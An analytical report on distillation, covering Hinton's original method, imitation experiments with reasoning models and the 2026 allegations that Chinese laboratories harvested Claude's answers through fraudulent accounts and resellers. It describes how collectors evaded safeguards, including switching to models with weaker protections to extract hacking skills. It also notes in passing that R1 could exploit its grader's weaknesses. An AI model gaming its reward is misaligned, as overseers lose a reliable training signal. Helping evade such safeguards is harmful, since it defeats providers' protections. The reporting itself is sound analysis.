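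Reinforcement learning also needs large numbers of checkable tasks. DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, trained on about 208,000 questions and made about 5.3 million attempts at them. These totals follow from 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions attempted 16 times, and 1.6 passes through the question set.

Software can grade a mathematics answer or a program, but it cannot grade an essay in the same way, and some tasks it can grade take a long time. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each check took so long. Its R1 model solved 49% of the problems on a standard software engineering test, compared with 42% for V3.

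The last scarce kind of training data is records of real use, such as what people ask for, which answers they accept and what they do next. These records mostly belong to the company that runs the product.

### Independent laboratories and internet companies

Chinese developers differ in their access to customer data. Alibaba's Qwen team, ByteDance's Seed, Tencent's Hunyuan and Xiaomi's MiMo belong to larger groups and can draw on how customers use those groups' shops, video apps, games or phones, much as Google's Gemini can draw on YouTube. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai are independent companies. Interconnected argues that independent laboratories are more desperate for good data and so rely more on rivals' models. It notes that the three companies Anthropic accused in February 2026 of collecting Claude's answers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, are all independent.

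Three companies are weak evidence for this pattern. Interconnected acknowledges that the larger groups may do the same without having been caught. By September, Anthropic's count had risen to five firms.

ByteDance is a better test of whether a company's own records of use can replace a stronger model's answers. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not distil other companies' models, because distillation would at best let it keep closing the gap and would make it hard to get ahead. According to the Hindustan Times article, which relies on a Chinese blog's paraphrase, Zhang acknowledged that this was causing ByteDance to fall behind. The company has other income, so it can offer a weaker model for a while. But if its records of use could fully replace a stronger model's answers, giving up those answers would not have set it back much.

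### The original method

Distillation began as a way for a company to shrink its own models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a small network, now usually called the student, to match the probabilities that a large one, the teacher, gave to every possible answer.

A network that classifies photographs first gives each possible label a raw score, z. It then converts the scores into probabilities, q:

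qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Suppose the network's scores for a photograph are 10 for "BMW", 4 for "garbage truck" and −2 for "carrot". At a temperature of 1 the probabilities are 99.75%, 0.25% and 0.0006%. At a temperature of 5 they are about 72%, 22% and 6.5%. The student can more easily learn from the second set that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than like a carrot, which it could not learn from the correct label alone.

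Training then adjusts the student to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = α × CE(correct label, student at T = 1) + (1 − α) × T² × CE(teacher at T, student at T)

CE is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the target. The first term rewards the right answer and the second rewards agreement with the teacher. The weight α sets the balance between them, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a much lower weight on the correct label. A higher temperature weakens the second term's influence on the student, and the factor T² compensates for this. Later papers, such as *KDExplainer* (2021), often write the second term as a divergence between the teacher's and student's probabilities, which gives the student the same target.

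On test images of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20.

Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the images they used for distillation. The student answered "3" too rarely until they corrected one setting, after which it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s only from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

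### What an API lets through

Each time a language model writes a token, it also produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. But companies that sell API access normally return only the tokens the model chose. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to Anthropic's accusations, points out that outside customers therefore can't use the 2015 method, and that what people now call distillation is better described as training on synthetic data.

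The formula's second term disappears, and the teacher's words replace the correct label. If the teacher gave "so" a probability of 60% and "therefore" 39%, the student receives only the word the teacher produced. The student's developer could estimate the probabilities by repeating the same prompt many times, but would have to pay for every repetition.

The work usually proceeds in this order. The follower gathers questions, sends them to the teacher and saves the replies. It may discard replies that fail a check. It then fine-tunes its own model to predict the saved text, token by token, exactly as if people had written it. What it saves can be:

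- **Answers**, which teach the student what a good reply looks like.
- **Worked solutions**, which also show the steps that lead to an answer.
- **Grades**, in which the teacher scores the student's own attempts and the scores serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek used its own V3 model as a grader when it trained R1. V3 compared each pair of answers four times, in random order, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs on which the preference was clear. It used them to train a separate model that scored R1's answers. Because R1 could learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses, DeepSeek used these scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps.

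A stronger model can also write the questions. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) started with ten questions and answers about facts in Wikipedia and had ChatGPT produce another 6,000 in the same style. A stronger model can therefore supply solutions, some graded tasks and imitations of what users ask, but not data on what a follower's own customers would do with a product.

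Some of this data shortage is a shortage of compute, because a developer with enough chips can generate synthetic data with its own models or open ones. Generating such data for Olmo 3, an open American model, took millions of chip-hours, according to Interconnects. Interconnects also describes using a paid API as a way for anyone to get more compute, since a company that cannot buy chips can still buy answers generated on someone else's.

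### Experiments with imitation

#### ChatGPT's style, 2023

The first careful test of the new kind of distillation found that it copied the wrong things. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's replies, mostly from conversations users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

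On tests of knowledge and problem solving, the same models improved little or got worse. The 13-billion-parameter model answered 20% of a set of factual questions correctly before the training and 15% after it, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. But the share of answers written in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

Narrow imitation worked much better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same model only on the 6,000 factual questions, its score rose from 20% to 27%. They concluded that fine-tuning mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has, so a follower gains more from a better pretrained model than from more imitation. They said they had tried only simple methods, and that more advanced ones might lead to a different conclusion.

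#### Copying R1's reasoning, 2025

Later experiments trained models on long worked solutions from stronger ones. DeepSeek fine-tuned several open models on 800,000 samples generated by its R1 model. Epoch AI estimates that these total about 4 billion tokens, which would cost $100,000 at an assumed $25 per million. The table shows the results for four versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on a high-school mathematics competition (AIME 2024) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

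| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student scored 28.9% on the mathematics problems, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of late 2024, scored 16.0%. On the science questions, where guessing among the four options would score 25%, the student scored 33.8% and Claude 65.0%. A small model can learn a method for competition problems from examples, but it seems too small to hold a graduate's knowledge of chemistry.

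The largest student, with 32 billion parameters, does nearly as much arithmetic per token as R1, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Its savings are mostly in memory and in the cost of training.

DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, letting it learn from its own attempts for more than 10,000 steps. That version scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA Diamond. The version trained to copy R1 scored 26 points higher in mathematics and seven points higher in science.

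Epoch AI says these students had access to R1's full probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on written samples. If the paper is right, an outsider who could see R1's complete reasoning could have done the same through an API.

Hindustan Times cites a July 2026 study in which 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model similarly raised a small model's score on a popular mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. The newspaper does not name the test or give the model's size, so these scores cannot be compared with those in the table.

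#### A few hundred examples

The 800,000 examples may have been far more than necessary, at least for mathematics. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) had R1 write one solution to each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on these solutions and compared it with three models that other teams had trained from the same starting model using only reinforcement learning.

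| Training method | Problems used | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 16.8% | 8.3% | 34.9% |
| Copying R1 | 920 | 61.2% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, DAPO | 17,000 | 50.6% | 32.9% | 48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 41.9% | 33.3% | 57.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, SimpleRL-Zoo | 8,000 | 27.3% | 10.2% | 48.4% |

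About 15% of R1's solutions had the wrong answer, and Hu and colleagues left them in the training data. They argue that the student learned a way of working. Its answers to the AIME 2024 problems averaged nearly 14,000 tokens, compared with about 1,100 for the starting model, and contained words such as "wait" and "alternatively" that mark a change of approach. When they blocked the student from writing these words, its scores fell but remained comparable, and it expressed the same behaviour in other ways.

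This helps explain why the result differs so much from the one in 2023. If each of R1's solutions was between 5,000 and 14,000 tokens long, the whole set held 5 million to 13 million tokens, well within the range that Gudibande and colleagues had tried, so the difference was in the content. R1's style includes checking steps and abandoning bad ideas, which is useful in itself, whereas ChatGPT's style was a tone of voice. The starting model was also stronger.

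The comparison leaves out the cost of training R1, the teacher model, which makes distillation look better than it is. Distillation appeals to followers because they avoid the cost of the teacher's reinforcement learning, but since the teacher still needs that training, distillation cannot replace reinforcement learning for the field as a whole.

Other experiments support Hu and colleagues' result. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) lists a 32-billion-parameter model, s1, that learned from only 1,000 worked solutions and beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. Hu and colleagues note that s1 started from a version of Qwen that had probably already been through some reinforcement learning. Another team used 3.2 million solutions to 540,000 problems and won a prize for AI systems in olympiad mathematics. The amount of teacher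 data can therefore vary by a factor of thousands, depending on what the student already knows and how much it has to improve.

#### Controlled work in 2026

Much of the research published in 2026 is about getting more out of each sample. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 131,000 openly available solutions, including wrong ones that other teams would have thrown away. Training pushed the student towards the correct solutions and away from the wrong ones. It scored 83.1% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, close to the 83.9% that DeepSeek's student of the same size scored after training on 800,000 samples.

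In *RLKD*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026) used software that breaks a solution into steps and rewards the student when the structure of its attempt resembles that of the teacher's reasoning. With 0.1% of the data, this beat the usual sequence of copying followed by reinforcement learning.

*Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the 920-example study, keeps the original finding but explicitly limits it to smaller models.

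*Skill-Aware Data Selection and Fine-Tuning for Data-Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) chose training examples according to the skills a student model lacked. The gains were concentrated in the skills that the training emphasised, which agrees with the 2023 result for factual questions. This makes training more efficient, but it is bad for anyone hoping to acquire all of a stronger model's abilities cheaply.

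Nearly all of these experiments used mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and student models far smaller than those Chinese companies release. They show that a model can learn a lot from a few good examples, but not how many it would need to learn to run a long software project.

### Where distillation runs out

#### Breadth

A student model loses more than its benchmark scores suggest. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities. It notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it treats as distilled versions of larger ones, often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual recall.

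Epoch AI bases its estimate that distillation cuts compute several-fold on this kind of evidence. By mathematics scores alone, distillation cut the R1 students' pretraining compute a hundredfold or more, but by GPQA scores only several-fold. Across a wider range of tests, Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one reason for this, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on its contribution.

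Model size matters less for the closest followers. A model as large as Moonshot's Kimi K3 has ample capacity to learn whatever a teacher could pass on. The difficulty would be covering every skill, since Moonshot has to query the teacher about each one it wants the model to learn. Adding teacher data carelessly can also do harm. Interconnects reports many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs made a student worse, and calls combining such data with everything else in training "fundamentally a research problem".

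#### The model's own attempts

In reinforcement learning, a rival's successful attempts are a poor substitute for a model's own. They consist of steps the model might never have taken, and they don't show its mistakes. So a follower has to generate the attempts itself, which uses most of the compute in reinforcement learning, according to Interconnects.

American developers now spend more than half of their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. A follower can copy some of the results, but the more a skill depends on long practice in a realistic environment, the more of that practice the follower has to pay for.

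On-policy distillation lies between copying and practice. The student model writes and the teacher corrects it token by token, so the student learns from its own attempts. This takes a lot of compute, because the student has to keep writing new text throughout training. *Fast and Effective On-Policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) found that the opening of each attempt carries the strongest training signal, and that stopping there matched the full method with between half and a fortieth of the training compute. The standard form of the technique needs the teacher's token probabilities, so developers can use it with their own models and open ones they can download, but it is of little use with a model behind an API.

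#### Hidden reasoning and withheld models

Worked solutions teach much more than answers alone, so leading companies have reason to hide them. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from the start. Google at first showed its Gemini models' reasoning and then stopped, which Interconnects attributes to the fear of distillation.

An API still returns the text that a model writes after it has finished reasoning, and this text is useful for training. *When Internalization Fails* (2026) compared kinds of shortened training material that might teach student models to reason more briefly. The teacher model's final text worked best, beating generic summaries of the same length. But the study compared only shortened versions, so it doesn't show that final answers could replace the full reasoning.

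A company can also keep its best model to itself, or sell it only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. A follower then has to learn from the second-best model, though its own model may still surpass that one. Interconnected writes that a student model can never be more capable than its teacher, but Interconnects gives a counterexample from Anthropic. A version of the mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time the company's best model, even though Interconnects thinks it learned largely from the bigger Opus. A student can surpass its teacher through improvements from other sources, but it must get those improvements without the teacher's help.

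### Distilled data as a starting point

Some researchers argue that distillation matters less than people think, because followers use most of the copied data only to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. They say the large gains come afterwards, from the model's own practice, so cutting off access to answers from rivals' models would slow followers only briefly.

The mathematics of DeepSeek's training method shows why a starting point helps at all. The method scores each of the 16 attempts at a question by comparing it with the others:

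advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16

If a model fails all 16 attempts at a question, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a certain kind of question 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 16 attempts on only 15% of such questions. If training on examples copied from a stronger model raises its success rate to 10%, the share rises to 81%. The same chips then yield useful training signals from about five times as many questions.

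R1-Zero is the strongest evidence that a follower could do without copied examples. It began reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, with no worked solutions from people or other models, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1, which first received a few thousand prepared examples, reached 79.8%. The examples mainly made the model's reasoning easier to read, since R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese.

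R1-Zero had some outside help, because DeepSeek found that the web pages in V3's pretraining data included many answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add any on purpose. To check whether this mattered, it repeated the reinforcement learning with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that Alibaba had released before o1 existed. That model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. So reinforcement learning can produce reasoning in a model that had no reasoning model to copy, although the gain was far smaller than R1-Zero's.

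Other results suggest that the starting point has a lasting effect. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) applied more reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's distilled students and raised their scores considerably. But the gains were largest on problems the students could already solve fairly often, and the 14-billion-parameter version solved just one AIME problem that it couldn't solve before. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) started the same training from several distilled 7-billion-parameter models. Two that started out similar ended closer together, but a large initial gap in quality remained substantial after training.

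The two sets of results are compatible because the value of copied examples depends on how strong the pretrained model already is. DeepSeek's early attempts at pure reinforcement learning failed on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and worked only on models with 32 billion or more. Moonshot and DeepSeek, whose pretrained models have about a trillion parameters, probably need answers from a rival's model much less than a start-up or a university does.

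A large follower that lost access to a stronger model could still make its own starting data. It could hire experts, and Interconnected expects a Chinese data industry to appear if there is demand, since the business needs little capital or technology. It could also have its own model attempt each problem many times and keep the successful attempts, as DeepSeek did between two stages of R1's training. That takes more chips, which most Chinese developers are short of.

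## How much have followers gained by collecting answers from rival models?

A follower short of chips can collect a better model's answers instead of generating its own training data. American companies and US government agencies say that most leading Chinese developers have done this on an enormous scale. There is considerable evidence that they did, though much of it comes from a company that competes with them. It is far harder to establish how much the answers helped. In February 2026 Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not quantify them precisely, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.

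### The allegations

Anthropic's blog post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) made the first detailed accusation, that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its reply) with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the companies gained access through resellers and false accounts that disguised who was asking.

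Anthropic says it traced the traffic partly through details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also watched MiniMax collect answers for a model MiniMax had not yet released. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

In June, Anthropic sent two US senators a letter linking 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and gave counts for five of them. The last column below divides each count by the length of its period.

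| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 0.4 million | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million exchanges, but the counts cover such different periods that they cannot be used to rank the companies. In the two weeks counted for DeepSeek, it collected exchanges at more than three times Moonshot's daily rate, and nobody outside the companies knows what it did in other weeks. Alibaba's June and September figures overlap, so they cannot be added together. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, Alibaba averaged at least 2.2 million exchanges a day after 5 June, over three times its earlier rate.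 Anthropic may also have become better at recognising Alibaba's accounts, which would explain some of the increase.

The counts also mix different uses. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own training systems. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, showed them Claude's replies as if its own Kimi model had written them, and kept at least some for training. Anthropic says DeepSeek did the same with some users of coding tools.

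Requests like these are unusually good training material because they pair what real customers want with a stronger model's answers. Moonshot would also have avoided using its own chips to answer those customers, and in July it was short of chips for that purpose.

The counts also leave out some collection. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. It also says MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company, probably to collect the data that passed through it.

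Nobody outside Anthropic can check these numbers, and the company has an interest in them. It competes with all seven developers and wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal, according to AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI. But OpenAI has made a similar accusation. It told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect answers, according to Just Security, a website on law and security policy.

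On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. The agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists the American models each company targeted. It adds that the agencies were more cautious about Beijing's role, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

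The advisory also criticizes DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost for leaving out the cost of distilled data. The figure leaves out many other costs too, and distilled data is probably not a large one.

The models provide some independent evidence. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes introduce themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. Epoch AI describes attempts to trace similarities between models from the words they overuse, which suggest that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs to those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this, because it has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

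### What Chinese companies and officials say

The accused companies have mostly said nothing, and none of the six in the advisory answered The Next Web's requests for comment. The main exception is Moonshot, which told China's *National Business Daily* in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times. Moonshot was denying that distillation explains K3's quality, which is a narrower claim than saying it never collected Claude's answers. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

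Chinese officials defend the practice. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a July meeting in Chengdu where American officials warned that some collection could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side replied that distillation is a standard technique and said it was open to acting where distillation did amount to theft, but made no concrete commitments. On 1 August *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main journal of theory, went further and presented distillation as a way of keeping AI open to the whole world.

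Distillation is legal and common everywhere, and both sides of the dispute accept that. They disagree over permission, because OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict using their models' output to build competitors. Chinese developers seem to find these limits unclear or uncomfortable. One person told Reuters that they had asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

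Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Chinese institutions wrote these for their own purposes, so the evidence does not rely on American companies' claims. The documents show researchers openly using American models. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 in 2024, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce material in languages other than Chinese.

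A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that collecting rivals' answers appeals to companies short of compute because the answer to one expensive query can be reused in many later training runs. The documents show that the practice is routine, but they mostly concern smaller and more specialised models and do not measure its effect on a flagship model.

### From exchanges to tokens

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and worked on the open model Olmo 3, made the first public estimate of how much text the February figures represent. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together would have collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, and that MiniMax would have collected most of them. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set held 20 billion. Lambert thought this much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training, and that it would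 have been reasonable to make Olmo 3's set ten times larger.

Collecting the answers would also have been cheap. At $25 per million tokens, the price Epoch AI assumes for generating worked solutions, 400 billion tokens cost $10 million, compared with the $180 million MiniMax spent on compute in the first nine months of 2025.

By the same arithmetic, the 190 million exchanges in Anthropic's September report come to between 1.9 trillion and 4.8 trillion tokens, about 95 to 240 times Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. For comparison, DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Nobody fine-tunes on trillions of tokens, so the companies must have used most of the exchanges for something else or thrown them away. That fits Anthropic's description of Z.ai using Claude to clean data, and Lambert's remark that most distillation uses a great many tokens to refine existing data into a few good examples.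 DeepSeek used only 4 billion tokens to distill R1's reasoning into much smaller models, so past some point another billion probably adds little.

In February, Lambert judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter for its V4 model and were probably the work of a small team. In July, by Anthropic's count, DeepSeek collected 80 times as many in two weeks. V4 came out in April, so Lambert may well be right about that model, but his judgement does not apply to the next one.

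### What the answers are worth in months

Estimates of how much distillation has helped range from hardly at all to "the main reason" the gap has narrowed. An unnamed American official gave Reuters the latter view. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed it, saying distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three sources have a stake in the question.

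Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models, guesses that collecting rivals' answers reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold. That saving can be converted into months, as a gap in chips can. If the leaders' compute grows fivefold a year and better methods multiply its value by three to ten each year, a follower that lost a threefold saving would fall three to five months further behind. Losing a sixfold saving, the most that Epoch AI's evidence from Olmo 3 allows, would set it back five and a half to eight months.

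Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, has a similar estimate. Hindustan Times puts Chinese AI three to six months behind and reports Khan's view that the gap could almost double without distillation. On the same growth assumptions, adding three to six months is equivalent to losing a two- to sevenfold saving. The agreement is some evidence, but both figures are informed guesses, and Khan said only that the gap "could" grow this much. Epoch AI has found an average lag of seven months since 2023. Nearly doubling that would bring the gap close to 14 months, the widest Epoch has recorded in that time.

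Lambert doubts that the effect is so large. He wrote in February that he would not call distillation a crucial factor in Chinese developers' later-stage training, and especially not one whose effect could be clearly measured in months, partly because a lead in any one skill fades quickly. Claude was the best model to distill for agent work that winter, but he expected several others to be nearly as good within months, as had already happened with mathematics.

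*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, goes further, arguing that losing access to rival models would not greatly hamper Chinese developers. According to the essay, copied examples help a model reach its first few successes, but this is rarely the bottleneck in reinforcement learning. The hard parts are building varied practice tasks that the model cannot cheat on and checking its answers reliably, and a developer has to do both itself. Zyphra prefers distilling from models to paying human experts because it is far cheaper, so the researcher has reason to play down the practice but also knows from experience what it provides.

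The two sides may be closer than they sound. Epoch AI estimates how much money and compute a company would lose by replacing collected answers with paid experts and its own chips. The Zyphra essay is about whether progress would stop without those answers, and nobody careful claims that it would. The two sides disagree about how expensive the substitutes are, and Chinese developers had little reason to find out while Claude's answers were easy to get.

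### Autumn 2026 as a test

In the autumn the answers became harder to get. Anthropic and OpenAI closed a gap, found in August, that had let outsiders read the reasoning their models produce before answering. On 12 October Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced that new measures had cut the data distillers collected by "around 90 to 99 percent". Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports more precisely that distillers now extracted 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of Claude's reasoning. Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, and it also began charging for requests it refused to answer.

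There are several reasons to be cautious about the headline figure. Anthropic calls the evidence early and has said the measures may not last. It can only count the collection it detects, so a company that disguised its collection better would appear to have stopped. The figure covers Claude's reasoning, which is the most valuable part, but anyone with an account can still see its finished answers. Collection was also so extensive to begin with that much of it may remain. A 90% cut to a campaign of Alibaba's size would leave 15 million exchanges, more than MiniMax's whole campaign in the February report. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 million, which would be a real shortage for a large developer.

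The defenses also cost Anthropic money. ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* says the company has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, and Hindustan Times puts the possible loss at 5% to 7% of revenue. That would be $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion of the $16.29 billion Anthropic took in during the first half of 2026. The exchanges in the September report would have cost perhaps $50 million to $120 million at $25 per million tokens. So either the campaigns were far larger than Anthropic counted, or most of the lost revenue comes from other people who used the same resellers, such as ordinary programmers in China.

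A few weeks later there were signs of an effect. Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Another person, who knows Moonshot's operations, said the safeguards had slowed that company too. Moonshot had begun to distil from Google and Meta models, whose latest releases were good enough to be attractive for this purpose.

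These anonymous remarks are better evidence than they seem, because Moonshot publicly attributes its gains to architecture and people close to a company rarely volunteer that it depends on a rival. But they may also find it easier to blame American defenses than their own engineering. GLM-5.5 was designed with roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released in the meantime in late November, and models that make such a jump often run late.

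#### Separating the defenses from the chip rule

American restrictions on overseas computing, which took effect on 19 November, cannot explain much of GLM-5.5's delay up to that point. A model due out in November would have finished most of its training before the rule existed, and data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain licences. Suppliers may have reduced service early, though.

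The prediction that GLM-5.5 might slip into 2027 and Moonshot's fear that a year or more could pass between major releases both concern losing compute, so the Moonshot figure does not measure whether the distillation defenses work.

From now on the two effects will be hard to separate. If the best Chinese models are ten months behind in the summer of 2027, both Khan and the defenders of chip controls will be able to cite that as support. Comparing companies may help a little, because Moonshot and Alibaba reportedly depend more on foreign data centres than the others do. A slowdown at DeepSeek would therefore point more towards distillation than a slowdown at Moonshot would. But the comparison is weak, since Z.ai also expects the compute rule to hurt.

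#### Switching teachers

Moonshot's move to Google and Meta was the most informative event of the autumn. Anthropic describes an earlier, similar case. Z.ai tried to collect hacking skills from Claude Fable, gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, expressly because its staff thought the safeguards there were weaker. The effect of one company's defenses therefore depends on how good the next available model is. If that model is two months behind the best one, a follower loses about two months on the skills it copies, and possibly less.

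A cut-off would have to cover every strong model to have the full effect Khan describes, and any company that refused to take part would gain customers. The American agencies recommend that providers share information about collectors. They also suggest quietly giving suspected collectors slightly altered answers, which would make the data less useful but would also harm honest customers who were wrongly suspected. Withholding a model seems to work better, since Anthropic says it has seen no attempt to distil its Mythos models.

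In April, Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

### ByteDance's ban

ByteDance, a large Chinese developer, gave up the practice before anyone forced it to. In July its founder, Zhang Yiming, told its AI division, Seed, not to distil outsiders' models. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House, while the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that he thought copying would not take the company past its rivals. Both may be true, and AI Under Heaven, which sets out the two accounts, could not determine which reason mattered more.

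ByteDance looks like a useful comparison because it is a rich Chinese company working without the distillation its rivals use, and Zhang has acknowledged that it is falling behind. But according to a footnote in the same newsletter, ByteDance had banned distillation from closed models since 2023, after using OpenAI's products in its early work, and the July rule only extended the ban to other companies' open models. If people at Seed followed the earlier ban, ByteDance had gone without Claude's answers for three years, and its present weakness is not the result of the July rule.

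Zhang's argument is mostly about time. A follower can collect answers only after a stronger model is on sale. According to AI Under Heaven, Chinese equivalents tend to arrive four to six months after an American release. A company as quick as MiniMax can start collecting within a day, but training and testing still take weeks or months, so a follower stays behind in any skill it learns only by copying.

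Others in China share the worry. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it closed the gap between originality and imitation. The Shanghai Jiao Tong team that trained a model on o1's answers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work.

A company that distils can still take the lead. It can put the chips and money it saves into its own research, and Epoch AI notes that a follower close to the frontier is better placed to jump past it when it finds something new. DeepSeek and Moonshot have both published original methods while, according to Anthropic, collecting Claude's answers in bulk. The greater danger is that companies come to rely on distilling. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some laboratories distilled from Claude instead of building their own infrastructure "just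 to be fast". Hindustan Times reports that researchers at Chinese laboratories suggest companies may need this infrastructure once AI systems start to build their successors.

The same article compares China to a water-skier, who can sometimes move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. If that is right, American companies could slow down for safety without losing their lead, because their pursuers would slow down too. The companies' new defenses would then end a dependence that holds the pursuers back as well as helping them. But the comparison assumes that followers make no progress on their own, and their own research would still narrow the gap if the leaders stopped.

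## What do open models give a follower?

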